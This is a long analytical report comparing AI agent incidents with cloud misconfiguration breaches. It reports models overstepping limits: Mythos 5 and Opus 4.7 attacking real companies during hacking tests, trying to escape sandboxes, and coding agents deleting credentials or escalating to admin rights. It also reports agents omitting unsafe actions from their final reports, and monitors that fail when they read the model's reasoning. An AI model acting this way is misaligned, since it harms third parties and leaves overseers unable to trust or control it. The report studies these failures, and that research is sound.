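In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs the model during a test. Anthropic's reason was that the models arguably had good grounds to treat everything they found as simulated, since they had been told so in the prompt and such tests often include realistic details. If that was right, a more careful model could have made the same mistake, and the incidents belong in the first row of the table.

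On September 9, Anthropic withdrew that reading and found two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It still believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, so only its answer to the second question changed. This moves the incidents to the third row.

Some of the evidence was already in the July report. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognized that the company it was attacking was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its software would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their statements.

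### Rerunning edited transcripts

Anthropic tested those beliefs by cutting the transcripts at chosen points, editing what the model had just seen, and letting it continue. If a model had made an honest mistake about where it was, better evidence should have changed its behavior.

| Model and starting point | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to settle on its plan | None | About 45% of reruns acted outside the test network |
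| | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% still did |
| | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | None continued by the same route; 22% looked for a simulated way to do it |
| Opus 4.7, on finding a real company | None | 69% engaged with the company's system |
| | A record showing that the company was years old | 67% did |
| | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% did, almost all only reading |
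| | A note from the operator prohibiting access | None did |
| Research model, on recognizing a real company | None | 5.5% backed off within ten actions |
| | A statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | All backed off |

The signs that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did. The share of reruns in which it acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, and the copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said this about only 1% of them.

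Opus 4.7 already treated the company as real, so further proof made little difference. It stopped when it learned that it had no permission, which suggests that the original prompt was also at fault for not limiting where the model could look. Anthropic had proposed in July that clearer limits would probably have kept the models off the internet. The reruns only partly support this. A reminder of the limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the latest message, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns after it. An instruction at the very start might work better, because the model would not yet have begun the attack, but its effect would have to last through a run of almost 1,900 actions.

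In the original run, the research model stopped on its own after recognizing a real company, and in the July report Anthropic took this as a sign that newer models might respond better. The reruns suggest that the model stopped so soon partly by luck, which weakens the evidence for that conclusion.

The harness had other faults besides the open connection. The research model got into trouble after its target shut down automatically, leaving it with an impossible task. When Anthropic reran that moment and offered a way to quit without penalty, the model quit every time within four turns. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit its own impossible task eight times, but a misconfiguration stopped the command from working. That version should still have left other people's systems alone, but a working exit might have prevented the incident.

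Reruns are imperfect evidence because the model inherits whatever it had already done wrong, and because Anthropic relied on other models to grade most of the results. Reruns are still better evidence than the model's explanation. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could. A model's reasoning can likewise mislead an investigator who relies on it.

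### Trying other models in the same situation

Anthropic then ran eight models through simulated tests in which they could succeed only by going beyond the stated limits. This comes close to testing the second question directly. Out of 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

A different model would therefore have made harm much less likely, but not impossible, since even the lowest rate, Sonnet 5's, was 12%. Anthropic emphasizes that its newest models improve on Mythos 5, but three older ones had lower rates than either of them (21% for Opus 4.6, 22% for Opus 4.7 and 27% for Sonnet 4.6). Mythos 5 looks like an outlier, and the figures do not show steady progress.

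*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A company therefore cannot assume that the next model it upgrades to will take fewer unsanctioned actions.

The 82% does not estimate how often such harm happens in practice, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior and the models that called their surroundings fake were correct. In the July review, Anthropic found harm in six of 141,006 runs, although many of the 141,006 may have had an easier task or no open connection.

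The tests also raise a doubt about Anthropic's answer to the first question. In other simulated tasks, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in 59% of runs. Isolation would have prevented the real incidents only if it was strong enough to resist such attempts. It probably would have been, since the models in these incidents reached the internet by an open path. But a "correctly configured" sandbox has to withstand attempts to escape as well as have internet access turned off.

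While training Mythos 5, Anthropic made one version with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them. It released the version without them, partly because employees found it more usable, and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. Anthropic has not found a single root cause for the model's biased reasoning, but a version with more of these exercises showed less of it. So even the part of the harm due to the model leads back to a decision people made, with imperfect information, about which version to release.

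### Outside evidence

The September diagnosis is still mostly Anthropic's own. The company signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, for an investigation of at least eight weeks with access to transcripts and staff. METR does not appear to have published its findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published for METR in October, is a separate assessment based solely on Anthropic's August risk report, without the investigation's access to transcripts and staff.

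A separate incident gives better evidence about Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI deliberately gave the model internet access for a hacking test. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organizations. Because AISI knew the model had this access, correcting a mistaken setting could not have helped. This was a model fault, but AISI had also chosen to accept the risk of open access, which it no longer does as standard.

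*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined that incident for AISI using simulated copies of the test. It found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated, and that the model frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree. These findings support Anthropic's diagnosis of biased reasoning, although they concern a different incident.

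AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm, but it seems to define harm more narrowly than Anthropic does. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two also disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they could tell they were being tested. If the models behaved better because they recognized the test, a simulation would overstate how careful they are in real use.

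Some observers still put most of the responsibility on the configuration. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the incidents were a problem in the supply chain for evaluations, since one partner had built all four tests. The shared partner explains why the connection was open each time, but not why Mythos 5 behaved similarly in AISI's test, where nobody had left a connection open by mistake.

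### Overeager agents on harmless tasks

Hacking tests are unusual because the prompt asks the model to attack something. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary requests instead. They wrote 500 scenarios in which an agent could finish the task within its authority but could also exceed it. In one, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some trash and an old settings file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest. Three of the four agents in the example deleted the passwords.

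Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 trials with four coding programs (the hosts, in the terms used for the sales agent) and six models. They counted a run as overeager if the agent changed something outside its authority or read something sensitive. Three of the models ran in all four hosts:

| Host | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
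| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands asks before continuing, while the other three hosts are more permissive. It completed slightly more tasks than the others, so its low rates do not seem to come from doing less work. However, its figures leave out runs that timed out.

It makes no sense to divide responsibility between the deployment and the model into percentages. Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code is overeager in 27.7% of runs. Moving it to OpenHands lowers that rate by 26.6 points, which removes 96% of the overeager runs. Keeping Claude Code but switching to MiniMax-M2.7 lowers the rate by 15.9 points, which removes 57%. These shares add up to 153% because either change would remove many of the same runs.

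The table also suggests that how carefully a model acts depends on its host. Sonnet 4.6 was the worst of the three models in Claude Code and the best in Codex CLI. A company that chose its model using results from one host could get the opposite ranking in its own.

The wording of the request mattered too. In 76 pairs of Claude Code scenarios, the two scenarios differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to touch. Without that statement, the overeager rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% for GLM-4.6 and from 3.9% to 15.8% for Sonnet 4.6. The researchers had chosen those pairs by hand. In the more varied main set, the effect for GLM-4.6 was only 2.6 percentage points, so stating the limits helps, but perhaps not by much on a typical task.

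Qu and colleagues did not vary what the agents' credentials permitted, so the study supports asking for approval but does not directly test narrower tokens. Hosts also differ in their tools and built-in instructions, which could explain part of the gap. The rates may be somewhat too high, since a human check of 50 runs upheld only about three quarters of the flags. All the false alarms came from one type of scenario.

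### When agents meet ordinary errors

PocketOS's agent went wrong after a credential mismatch, and two of Anthropic's models went wrong after losing their targets. Jha and colleagues tested whether such obstacles make agents dangerous more generally. They gave agents simple tasks, such as summarizing a file or fetching data from a website, and simulated one of seven errors, including a missing file, a missing web page and a denied permission. The study covered five hosts and nine models.

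A language model graded 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (64.9%) as including at least one unsafe behavior of medium or high severity. By the same grading, 406 successful runs without an error included one behavior of medium severity and none of high severity. Leaving out error-free runs that failed makes that group look somewhat safer, but the gap is too large for this to explain.

The 64.9% figure counts false reports to the user as "unsafe", along with taking administrator rights and contacting strangers. When the web page was missing, GPT-5 in Codex made 80 false or unsupported claims in 120 runs. No permission setting would have prevented these failures.

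The figure also depends on the mix of errors, and a different mix could have produced a much lower total. More than half of the GPT-5 runs with errors involved the missing web page. By contrast, GPT-5 agents showed only four unsafe behaviors in 72 runs when a page loaded without the details the user wanted, and six when a piece of software was missing.

The harm almost vanished without the errors, but under the two questions the errors do not count as incorrect configuration. Missing pages and files are a normal part of any computer system, and no company can eliminate them. Most of the result therefore concerns how models respond to obstacles when they have wide access. Letting GPT-5 reason for longer did not reduce the rate.

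Permissions clearly contributed to some of the 64.9%. In the scenario with a denied permission, Jha and colleagues had left administrator rights available without a password, and GPT-5 agents planned, attempted or carried out an escalation to those rights 22 times in 72 runs. Requiring a password would have blocked the simplest route, and a more careful model would have told the user that it could not open the file. The pattern was the same at PocketOS, where fixing either the permissions or the model would have worked. But the study did not repeat the runs with narrower permissions, so it cannot show how many of the failures they would have prevented.

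An investigator also should not rely on the agent's account of what it did. In their final reports, the agents omitted 41% of the medium- and high-severity behaviors they had successfully carried out.

### Could any tool have done it?

Amazon said the Kiro outage could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. This is a sound claim about what was possible. Every combination of model and host in the table of overeager agents exceeded its authority at least once, and a Railway customer apparently deleted the wrong volume by hand shortly before the PocketOS accident. Correcting the role would protect Amazon against such errors whether an agent, another tool or a person made them.

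But the argument resolves only the first question. In the same scenarios, the rate of overeager runs varied from 0.2% to 27.7%, so the choice of tool can matter a lot even when every tool could cause the harm.

Neither experiment included people working by hand, so neither can refute Amazon's other statement, that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Amazon could test this by giving engineers and agents the same maintenance tasks, with the same role, in a disposable copy of the system.

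### Does a careful agent make loose permissions safe?

The opposite argument is that a company can leave permissions broad if its agent behaves well. This has some force, since unused permissions harm nobody, and narrowing permissions takes work and can break useful tasks.

Even an agent that rarely oversteps is likely to do so if it runs often enough. If an agent oversteps in 0.2% of runs, the lowest rate in the table, the chance of at least one such action over 500 independent runs is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. Ordinary tasks contain fewer traps than the benchmark tasks, so the true rate should be lower, but a busy company may run an agent thousands of times a week. If the agent's token grants broad permissions, one bad run can destroy a database.

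A company also cannot be sure that its agent is careful. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 before release and did not discover how severe its faults were. Even an accurate test result may no longer apply after the company changes the model or the host, even though the token stays the same.

Finally, care does not help when the agent lacks the information it needs. Even a very cautious agent could not have known that "Spring prices" contained a secret. The same is true of the Copilot fault, because the filter for confidential mail failed.

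The argument is strongest where the task requires a dangerous permission. An agent that deletes expired test databases needs permission to delete databases. The company can limit the agent's token to test databases, but the token would still let the agent delete one that a colleague needs. The company therefore depends on the agent to choose carefully, unless it requires a person's approval or adds a way to undo the deletion.

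## Comparing with cloud misconfiguration breaches

Companies have not been giving agents broad permissions for long enough to know how often this leads to harm. The nearest older case is cloud computing, where companies rent storage and computers from a provider over the internet. A developer can create a file store, an account or a key in minutes, and many teams do so without telling each other. Under what AWS calls shared responsibility, the provider protects its infrastructure and the customer manages access to the data. Statistics on the resulting faults took time to appear. According to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), breaches due to cloud misconfiguration did not have a category ten years earlier.

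### Four common faults

The best-studied fault is public storage. Cloud providers keep files in containers called buckets, and an owner can open a bucket to anyone on the internet. Public access makes sense for the images on a website, but it is dangerous when the owner believes the bucket is private.

*Stratosphere* (Cable, Gregory and colleagues, 2021) searched for cloud storage buckets at Amazon, Google and Alibaba. Owners choose their buckets' names, so the researchers gathered names from internet traffic records, search engines and public code, then trained programs to guess more, much as attackers guess passwords. They found 2.1 million buckets. About 173,000 let anyone list their files, and 10.6% of those held files that looked sensitive, such as private keys and copies of databases. The researchers judged by file names without opening the files, so some may have been harmless.

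Among public AWS buckets whose permission lists were readable, 13% also let anyone add or delete files. Only about a quarter of public AWS buckets had a readable list, and owners who leave the list open may be careless in other ways, so the rate across all public AWS buckets could be lower. Cable and colleagues rated AWS the least secure provider and blamed its complicated permissions, which come in more than 100 kinds, compared with 14 at Google. Google partly funded the research. Simple permissions can also leave buckets exposed. Alibaba offers only three settings, and 70 of its 123 buckets with readable lists let strangers write to them.

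Over-broad roles are the second fault. Microsoft (2021) assessed more than 150 organizations and found that over 90% of identities, meaning people and programs with accounts, used less than 5% of their permissions. A later edition, the *State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report*, found that 1% of permissions were in use. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), written with Cyera, covers permissions in workplace applications instead of cloud infrastructure. Across 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions, workers used 4% of their permissions over 90 days.

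All three companies sell products for controlling access. In all their figures, most permissions go unused, but an unused permission isn't necessarily excessive. A 90-day count would treat a permission that an accountant needs once a year as unused. Many of the unused permissions in Oso's data also belong to workers who did nothing in the application. Workers who were active in it used 17% of their permissions.

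Data on unused permissions also don't show how many breaches result from them. In a survey described in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Identity Security* (2025), 31% of organizations that had suffered a cloud breach gave excessive permissions as a cause.

A key keeps working after people forget about it. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) examined the cloud accounts of thousands of the monitoring company's customers. In 2023, 20% of AWS user accounts with a working key had one that was more than three years old. By 2026, 30% did. The share rose similarly at Google but fell at Microsoft, from about 17% in 2024 to 13%. Some of these keys are in daily use, so age only suggests neglect. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) estimates that 65% of organizations have "forgotten" credentials, but it includes keys that are in use and that nobody has replaced. Datadog and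 Tenable both sell security products.

Finally, an unsafe default is a risky setting that applies until somebody changes it. Microsoft's Azure cloud creates long-lived keys whenever a customer sets up its AI service, and Datadog found that 97% of the organizations using the service kept that default. Google's API keys were also unrestricted by default.

### How VERIS made accidents countable

The longest-running statistics on such faults come from Verizon, a telecommunications company that also investigates breaches for clients. Almost a hundred organizations, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers, send it anonymized cases. They record cases differently, so Verizon converts every case to VERIS, the Vocabulary for Event Recording and Incident Sharing.

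A VERIS record lists who acted, what they did, which asset it affected, and whether the asset lost confidentiality, integrity or availability. Actions fall into seven categories: malware, hacking, social (such as deceiving an employee), misuse, physical, environmental and error. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* defines error as anything "done (or left undone) incorrectly or inadvertently". Queensland Government's *Vocabulary for event recording and incident sharing framework overview* gives misconfigurations, programming errors and malfunctions as examples of error.

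The centrifuge offer would fit this form. The actor was internal, the action was an error, the asset was the document store, and the store lost confidentiality. An investigator can complete the record without naming an attacker or a motive. Because errors go into the same database as hacking and malware, Verizon can calculate what share of breaches errors cause.

The count has limits, though. Under VERIS rules, if an employee's misconfiguration leaves an application open and an outsider breaks in, the employee is not a threat actor in that breach. This is close to the three-question test, under which the same event would be an attack. But it also means that the same mistake by an administrator, leaving a database open, may count as an error if a security researcher finds the database and as hacking if a criminal does.

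Verizon also counts an event as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorized party. This excludes latent exposures and, in practice, most accidents that destroy data or stop a service. VERIS can record such accidents as incidents, but 1,750 of the 1,757 error incidents in the 2026 report were breaches. The error figures are therefore useful for accidents like the centrifuge offer but nearly useless for ones like the PocketOS deletion.

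### The share of breaches due to error

The 2026 report covers the year to October 2025. It classifies 1,750 of 22,624 breaches (7.7%) as miscellaneous errors, though Verizon gives the share as 8% on the cover and "nearly 9%" elsewhere. Sending data to the wrong recipient was the most common error, and misconfiguration and lost devices or documents were also in the top three. Misconfiguration therefore probably caused less than 4% of all breaches.

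Earlier figures come from Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* and the *Miscellaneous Errors* chapters of the 2024 and 2023 editions.

| Edition | Breaches due to error | Share of all breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 708 | 13% |
| 2023 | 512 | 9% |
| 2024 | 2,671 | 25% |
| 2025 | 1,449 | 12% |
| 2026 | 1,750 | 8% |

Most of the fall from 25% to 8% probably isn't a real improvement. Verizon attributes much of the 2024 jump to new contributors and the 2025 drop to another change in who sent data. Between 2025 and 2026, the number of error breaches rose by 21%, but their share fell because the total number of breaches in the database rose by 86%.

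IBM's annual study differs sharply from Verizon's on how many breaches had no attacker. The Ponemon Institute does the research, and IBM, which sells security products, pays for and publishes it. The latest edition covers 602 breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). FM Magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* reported that malicious attacks caused 55% of them, human error 23% and IT failure 22%. On these figures, 45% of breaches had no attacker, more than five times Verizon's share for errors. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million.

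The two studies choose their cases differently, and neither uses a random sample. Verizon says that ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment, may be overrepresented in its data because so many cases are available, which would lower the share of errors. Neither study separates faulty connections from other human errors, such as an email sent to the wrong person. Estimates of the share of agent accidents that needed no attacker will probably have the same problem, and could range from 8% to 45% depending on whose cases they count.

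### Whether safer defaults helped

In 2018, AWS introduced a setting that blocks public access to buckets, but it was on by default only for buckets created through the AWS website. Buckets created by scripts and other programs did not get it automatically until April 2023, according to AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022). AWS (2023) confirmed on April 28 that the new default applied in every region. Existing buckets stayed as they were, and AWS's security guidance page *ACCT.08* still warns that owners can open the older ones by mistake.

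The partial change in 2018 does not seem to have been enough. Cable and colleagues found that the share of vulnerable AWS buckets dipped in 2017 and 2018, then rose again by 2020.

The evidence for the later change is better. An earlier edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* reported that the share of AWS buckets with public access blocked rose from 73% to 79% in a year. On Azure, where Microsoft began blocking public access on new storage accounts in November 2023, the share of containers that were public fell from 5% to 2.6%.

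The defaults alone could plausibly explain the improvement at AWS, but less plausibly at Azure. If every new bucket was closed and nobody touched the old ones, the total number of AWS buckets must have grown by a factor of 27 ÷ 21, or about 29%, for the unblocked share to fall from 27% to 21%. That is believable for one year. Under the same assumptions, the number of Azure containers would have had to grow by a factor of 5 ÷ 2.6, or 92%, which is harder to believe. Some owners probably closed or deleted old containers as well, and Datadog also credits wider awareness of the problem for the rise in blocked buckets at AWS. Datadog (2025) found that adoption of these blocks was leveling off.

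It is less certain that safer defaults reduced breaches. Verizon reported in 2024 that misconfiguration had been declining for three years, and thought safer defaults were the most likely reason. But the decline began well before AWS's 2023 change. Verizon also suggested that researchers might be spending less time looking for open systems, or that criminals might be finding them first, in which case the breaches would be recorded as hacking instead of error.

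The number of cases may not have fallen. In the 2023 edition, Verizon attributed 21% of error breaches to misconfiguration, or about 108 of 512. The 2024 figure was about 10%, apparently also of error breaches, which would be about 267 of 2,671. The count more than doubled even though the share halved, again because the contributors had changed.

Safer defaults therefore probably reduced the number of open buckets, but nobody has shown that they reduced harm. They also didn't fix problems outside the settings they covered, such as old access keys, which became more common at AWS and Google over roughly the same years.

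### The risk from many connections

A small yearly risk per connection adds up. Suppose a company has 200 connections, and each has a 0.5% chance of a harmful fault in a year. If the faults are independent, the chance that none of the 200 has one that year is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 63%, and the company should expect one a year on average.

Real faults are often related. If the company made its connections from 20 templates, ten from each, a fault in one template would break all ten. Each connection would still have a 0.5% risk, but there would be only 20 separate chances of a fault. The chance of at least one fault would drop to 1 − 0.995²⁰, or 9.5%.

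| How the 200 connections are related | Chance of at least one harmful fault | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | Less than one in ten million |
| Twenty templates, ten connections each | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| One shared cause for all 200 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Every row averages one fault per year. When faults share a cause, bad years are rarer but much worse. A company with standard templates could go a decade without an accident and then have ten at once, so a clean record is weaker evidence of safety for that company than for one with 200 unrelated connections.

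Faults can also combine, as they did in the centrifuge case. The 200 connections make 19,900 pairs. If each pair has an extra one-in-100,000 chance per year of causing harm that neither connection could cause alone, and these chances are independent too, the 63% rises to 70%.

The 0.5% is invented for the example, and the answer depends heavily on it. If faults are independent, a risk of 0.1% per connection gives an 18% chance of at least one accident, and a risk of 2% gives a 98% chance. Verizon's 8% cannot replace the 0.5%. In an appendix to the 2026 report, the risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue warns against reading a share of breaches as a company's chance of having one. The report covers only organizations whose breaches were detected and reported.

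A company would do better to estimate the rate from its own history, dividing past harmful faults by the number of connections and the number of years. It would need a lot of history, because with 200 independent connections, each with a 0.5% chance of a harmful fault per year, it would still have a 13% chance of going two years without one.

### What carries over to agents

The causes of cloud misconfiguration breaches apply well to agent integrations. People can add a connection to an agent as easily as they can create a storage bucket, nobody sees all the connections together, and customers tend to keep the provider's defaults. Repairs may also be slow. Verizon found that it took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and misconfigured permissions in the cloud accounts of companies' outside suppliers. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access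 controls* (Joos, 2026) reports that about one in five companies with an AI-related incident traced the entry point to a compromised API, a connected application or a misconfigured cloud service. That figure includes both attacks and configuration faults, so it does not show how many of these incidents were accidents.

Faults turn into harm differently in the two cases. An open bucket does no harm until somebody finds it, though this may happen quickly. Cable and colleagues set up 35 vulnerable AWS buckets as decoys and recorded the first unsolicited requests within a day, while AWS took four months to warn them. None of the visitors tried to write to the decoys, although the permissions allowed it. *Using Honeybuckets to Characterize Cloud Storage Scanning in the Wild* (2023), a later decoy experiment, also found people scanning for open buckets and exploiting them. An owner who notices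 an open bucket before a stranger exploits it can close it and prevent the harm.

An agent can discover excess access without help from an outsider. At PocketOS, the agent found the broad token itself, and the owner had no time to react. The low figures for permission use are therefore less reassuring for agents than for people. Oso's data suggest that if an agent inherits an active worker's account, the worker has not used about 83% of those permissions in the past 90 days.

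Oso goes further and argues that agents run without limits, testing what they can do and then doing it. But its permission data come from human workers and so cannot support this claim. Qu and colleagues found that how often agents overstep varies widely with the model and host. Agents will use some permissions that people would have left unused, but nobody has measured how many.

Outsiders are also less likely to find an agent's faults. Verizon says security researchers discover most of the misconfigurations it records, which they can do because an open bucket is visible from the internet. They cannot see that a sales agent inside a company has a token for the whole department's mail. Statistics on agent faults will therefore depend much more than cloud statistics did on companies finding and reporting their own mistakes.

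Safer defaults will also be harder to design for agents than for cloud storage. Most buckets never need to be public, so blocking public access does not disrupt most customers. An agent that cannot read or change anything is useless, and each company needs its agents to do different things. A provider can still set cautious defaults, such as short-lived keys, but it cannot know in advance which of a customer's folders an agent should be able to read.

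## Counting agent incidents

The public counts of agent incidents come from smaller efforts than Verizon's, each with its own rule for what to include.

Four collections of agent incidents are worth reading closely. Halamish and Tokarev sorted public incident reports for the data security company Cyera. The website rewardhacking.org gathers users' complaints about agents, and *3,607 Reasons to Review Your Codex CLI Configuration* (Vaughan, 2026) gives its figures. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which agents went against their users' intentions. The AI security company Enkrypt AI runs the *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which gives each event a permanent number.

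| Collection | Dates | Rule for inclusion | Who or what did the coding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyera | September 2023 to May 2026 | Public reports of AI incidents relevant to businesses | Claude Opus 4.7, then people | 7,246 reports; 344 relevant; 188 with no attacker |
| rewardhacking.org | January 2025 to June 2026 | Users' posts on GitHub, Hacker News, LessWrong and X | A language model, with no check that each report is genuine | 3,607 reports; 1,566 (43.4%) labeled overeager |
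| METR | Collected for a report on February and March 2026, with later additions | The agent acted "clearly against the user's intention" | METR, with a language model to search documents and another to score severity | 44 incidents |
| Agent Incident Registry | Version of September 4, 2026 | Disclosed events with a source and a word-for-word quotation | A program that applies fixed rules, then a curator | Four classes of event, with real harm marked separately |

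None of the four measured how many agents were running or how many tasks they did. A count can therefore rise because agents fail more often, because companies use more of them, or because more people report failures.

### Cyera's 188 cases

Halamish and Tokarev found no attacker in 188 of the 344 business incidents, or 55%. They also sort incidents into three groups: 59 with poor access control, bypassed safeguards or extra privileges, 22 with exposed data, and 137 with real-world damage. These add up to 218, which is 30 more than 188. Some incidents may belong to two groups, or the groups may include incidents that did have an attacker, but the article mentions neither possibility. The chart of the 137 damaging incidents also disagrees with the text:

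| Type of damage | Text | Chart |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data or code | 65 | 69 |
| Disrupted service | 30 | 30 |
| Hidden corruption | 23 | 29 |
| Financial harm | 19 | 10 |
| Total | 137 | 138 |

These discrepancies are too small to overturn the finding that many of the reported incidents had no attacker. The way the incidents are grouped is a bigger problem for counting integration accidents. The 59 access incidents include both agents that a company deployed with no limits, a configuration fault, and agents that broke through limits, which is at least partly a model fault. If all 59 were integration accidents, they would make up 17% of the 344, 27% of the 218 or 31% of the 188. The real number could be lower, but it could also be higher because Halamish and Tokarev discuss PocketOS under deletions rather than access.

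They write that the most expensive incidents came from software "doing exactly what it was told", but they report that the agent in their leading example, PocketOS, overrode explicit safety instructions. They also conclude that five controls would have prevented most of the 344 incidents, but they describe no test of this, and a company that sells data security has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

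Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January through November 2025, followed by a jump in December. They attribute the jump to the arrival of coding tools that act unattended. This is plausible, but they give no figures for how many people were using such tools. Dates in incident databases can also mislead. The AI Incident Database, one of Cyera's sources, added 109 records between February and April 2026, but not all of them describe events from those months (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). A plot of the trend should therefore use the date of each event.

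### Collections of misbehavior

Vaughan reports that the classifier rated 79% of the complaints in the rewardhacking.org total negligible or minor and 3.4%, or about 120, severe or irreversible. A complaint can have several labels, so the categories overlap. The 43.4% is a share of complaints, not the chance that an agent will overstep on a given task.

The collection also reflects its compilers' view of the cause. *Your AIs don't do what you want, this is really bad*, which they wrote, treats overeagerness as a kind of reward hacking, in which a model pursues whatever scored well in training instead of what the user wants. It argues that training has taught models that finishing a task earns more reward than respecting a safeguard. That may be true in many cases, but a classifier that chooses among kinds of misbehavior cannot show that someone gave a token too much access. Vaughan names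 ten of the fourteen categories, and none of those ten covers a faulty permission or a forgotten connection. The PocketOS deletion could be labeled overeager, destructive and unauthorized access without any record of the token's scope.

Vaughan thinks the patterns are too consistent to dismiss. Some of that consistency could come from the classifier, which applies the same categories to every post.

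METR instead looked for agents that knowingly exceeded their task or concealed what they had done. Of its 44 incidents, 18 came from its own evaluations, where staff picked the most interesting from more than 100 cases of cheating. Another 21, almost half the list, came from published model descriptions by Anthropic, a company that publishes a lot about its models' faults. Three came from an OpenAI blog post and two from anonymous companies. METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse incidents.

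METR's rule excludes most pure integration accidents. The centrifuge offer would not qualify, because the agent did what the account manager asked and had no reason to think the price was secret. PocketOS could qualify, because the agent deleted something nobody had asked it to delete. So the list can include accidents that combine a configuration fault with a model fault, but not those in which a careful model would have done the same harm. The 44 incidents on the list are therefore not evidence that misalignment causes more accidents than integration does.

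### Separating harm from demonstrations

Enkrypt AI separates how an event came about from whether a real party suffered real consequences because of an agent, two questions that other lists often mix together. An event can come about as an attack or misuse "in the wild", a safety failure in which no adversary supplied the trigger, a disclosed vulnerability, or a research demonstration. A researcher who breaks into a live system to prove a point has shown a capability, but Enkrypt AI counts this as harm only if somebody suffered from it.

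A reader can therefore look up safety failures that did harm, which is close to what a count of integration accidents needs. The coding also distinguishes an agent that acted from a person who acted on its output, so it would capture the Meta forum case, in which an employee followed the agent's bad advice. But it answers only the first of the test's three questions, whether an attacker was necessary. It records what the agent could reach and whether a safeguard held, but not what the owners believed about the connection. Enkrypt AI also warns that its counts depend on who publishes.

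Whether most incidents appear intentional can depend on which events are counted. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to code the AI Incident Database and tags 51% of incidents as intentional. Williams and Yampolskiy found malicious intent in only eight of 92 older incidents, and Cyera found no attacker in most of its business cases. The MIT figure covers all kinds of AI. Of the 426 incidents the tracker assigns to malicious actors, 329 involve fraud, scams or manipulation, such as criminals using AI to deceive victims. Few of those would belong in a study of company agents.

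### What surveys add

Surveys can reach companies that never publish their accidents. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found in a survey that 65% of organizations had at least one agent incident in a year. It lists data exposure (61%), disruption (43%) and financial cost (35%) among the effects. Token Security paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The announcement of the results doesn't define an incident or give causes, so the 65% could include attacks, model errors and integration accidents in any proportion.

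The Cloud Security Alliance found in a survey for a different sponsor, Zenity, that 47% of organizations had a security incident involving an agent in the past year. The 18-point gap between the two surveys could come from the wording or from who answered. The Zenity survey also found that agents had exceeded their intended permissions at 53% of organizations. This figure is more relevant because an agent can exceed its intended permissions only if its actual permissions were wider or it got around a control. But the survey does not separate these explanations or show how often harm followed.

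Survey figures also change meaning as people repeat them. Anhaia's *Two-Thirds of AI-Agent Security Incidents Share One Pattern* cites the 65% to support a claim about causes. But the survey measured the share of organizations that had an incident, so it can't show how many incidents share a pattern. An organization with fifty serious incidents counts the same as an organization with one trivial incident.

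### The records an investigator needs

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework for finding causes that borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation. It has three groups of factors:

- **System factors** stay the same wherever people use the agent. They include its training, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools.
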